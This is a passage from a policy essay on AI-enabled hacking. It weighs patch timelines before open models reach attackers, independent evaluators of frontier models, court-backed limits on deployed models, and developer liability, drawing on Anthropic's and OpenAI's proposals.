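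#### What defenders could do in four to seven months

Suppose defenders get a strong closed model on 1 January, and a similar open model comes out four to seven months later, between 1 May and 1 August. Software makers spend January searching their code for flaws. They then take 90 days to fix what they found, which is the deadline that security researchers often set before publishing a flaw, so the updates are ready around 1 May. Customers then have between zero and three months to install them before attackers get the open model, depending on when it comes out.

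Organisations can also prepare without waiting for updates. A hospital can disconnect machines that don't need the internet, require a second proof of identity at login, separate medical equipment from office computers, and check that it can restore its records from backups. These measures help even against flaws that nobody has found yet. Britain's NCSC has urged organisations to carry out such basic measures properly and to use AI in their own defence.

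Four to seven months is not enough time to replace most old equipment that can no longer receive updates. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that governments strengthen the software the internet runs on, provide technical support to operators of critical infrastructure and replace their outdated systems. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that the most important of these investments take years. The extra months would be most useful for repairing widely used software, where one fix protects many organisations.

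### Designs between a promise and preclearance

Legislators have options between trusting companies and approving every model. A mild one is an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, which Illinois will require from 2028. The evidence from Responsible Care gives reason to expect little from audits that only check procedures. Anthropic proposes a more demanding review, in which an outside evaluator examines the models and safeguards, assesses the danger and publishes any disagreement with the developer. Unlike a compliance audit, that review could expose a weak framework.

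A developer could still choose the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that governments could prevent this by licensing and rating evaluators, then assigning highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer. Khan questions whether the government needs private evaluators while there are so few frontier developers. Government testers could use classified knowledge of attacks, and companies would not pay them. But private evaluators would be harder for politicians to influence, so there is a case for using both.

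Legislators could also permit stopping a model only in emergencies or for particular violations. In one version of Anthropic's proposal, an agency would have to ask a court for fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, a temporary measure could take effect before a court ruled, but it would lapse unless a court upheld it.

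Under that version, the agency could act only on a listed violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of the danger. This protects developers from hostile officials, but it makes the agency depend heavily on the evaluator. If an evaluator missed a danger that the NSA had noticed, the agency could not act until it showed that the evaluator was unqualified or not independent, or had too little time or access.

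Liability instead lets victims sue the developer after an attack, so no release has to wait and legislators don't need to set a threshold that will go out of date. OpenAI's blueprint opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harms, and Anthropic would not let a developer escape lawsuits just by following federal rules. But Khan points out that OpenAI leaves open how careful a developer must be, who could sue and whether following the rules would count as a defence.

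Even with clear answers, liability would be hard to apply to hacking. An exploit doesn't normally show which model wrote it, so a hacked hospital might never find out whom to sue. If it did, a developer with $900 million in yearly revenue could not pay for a $10 billion disaster.
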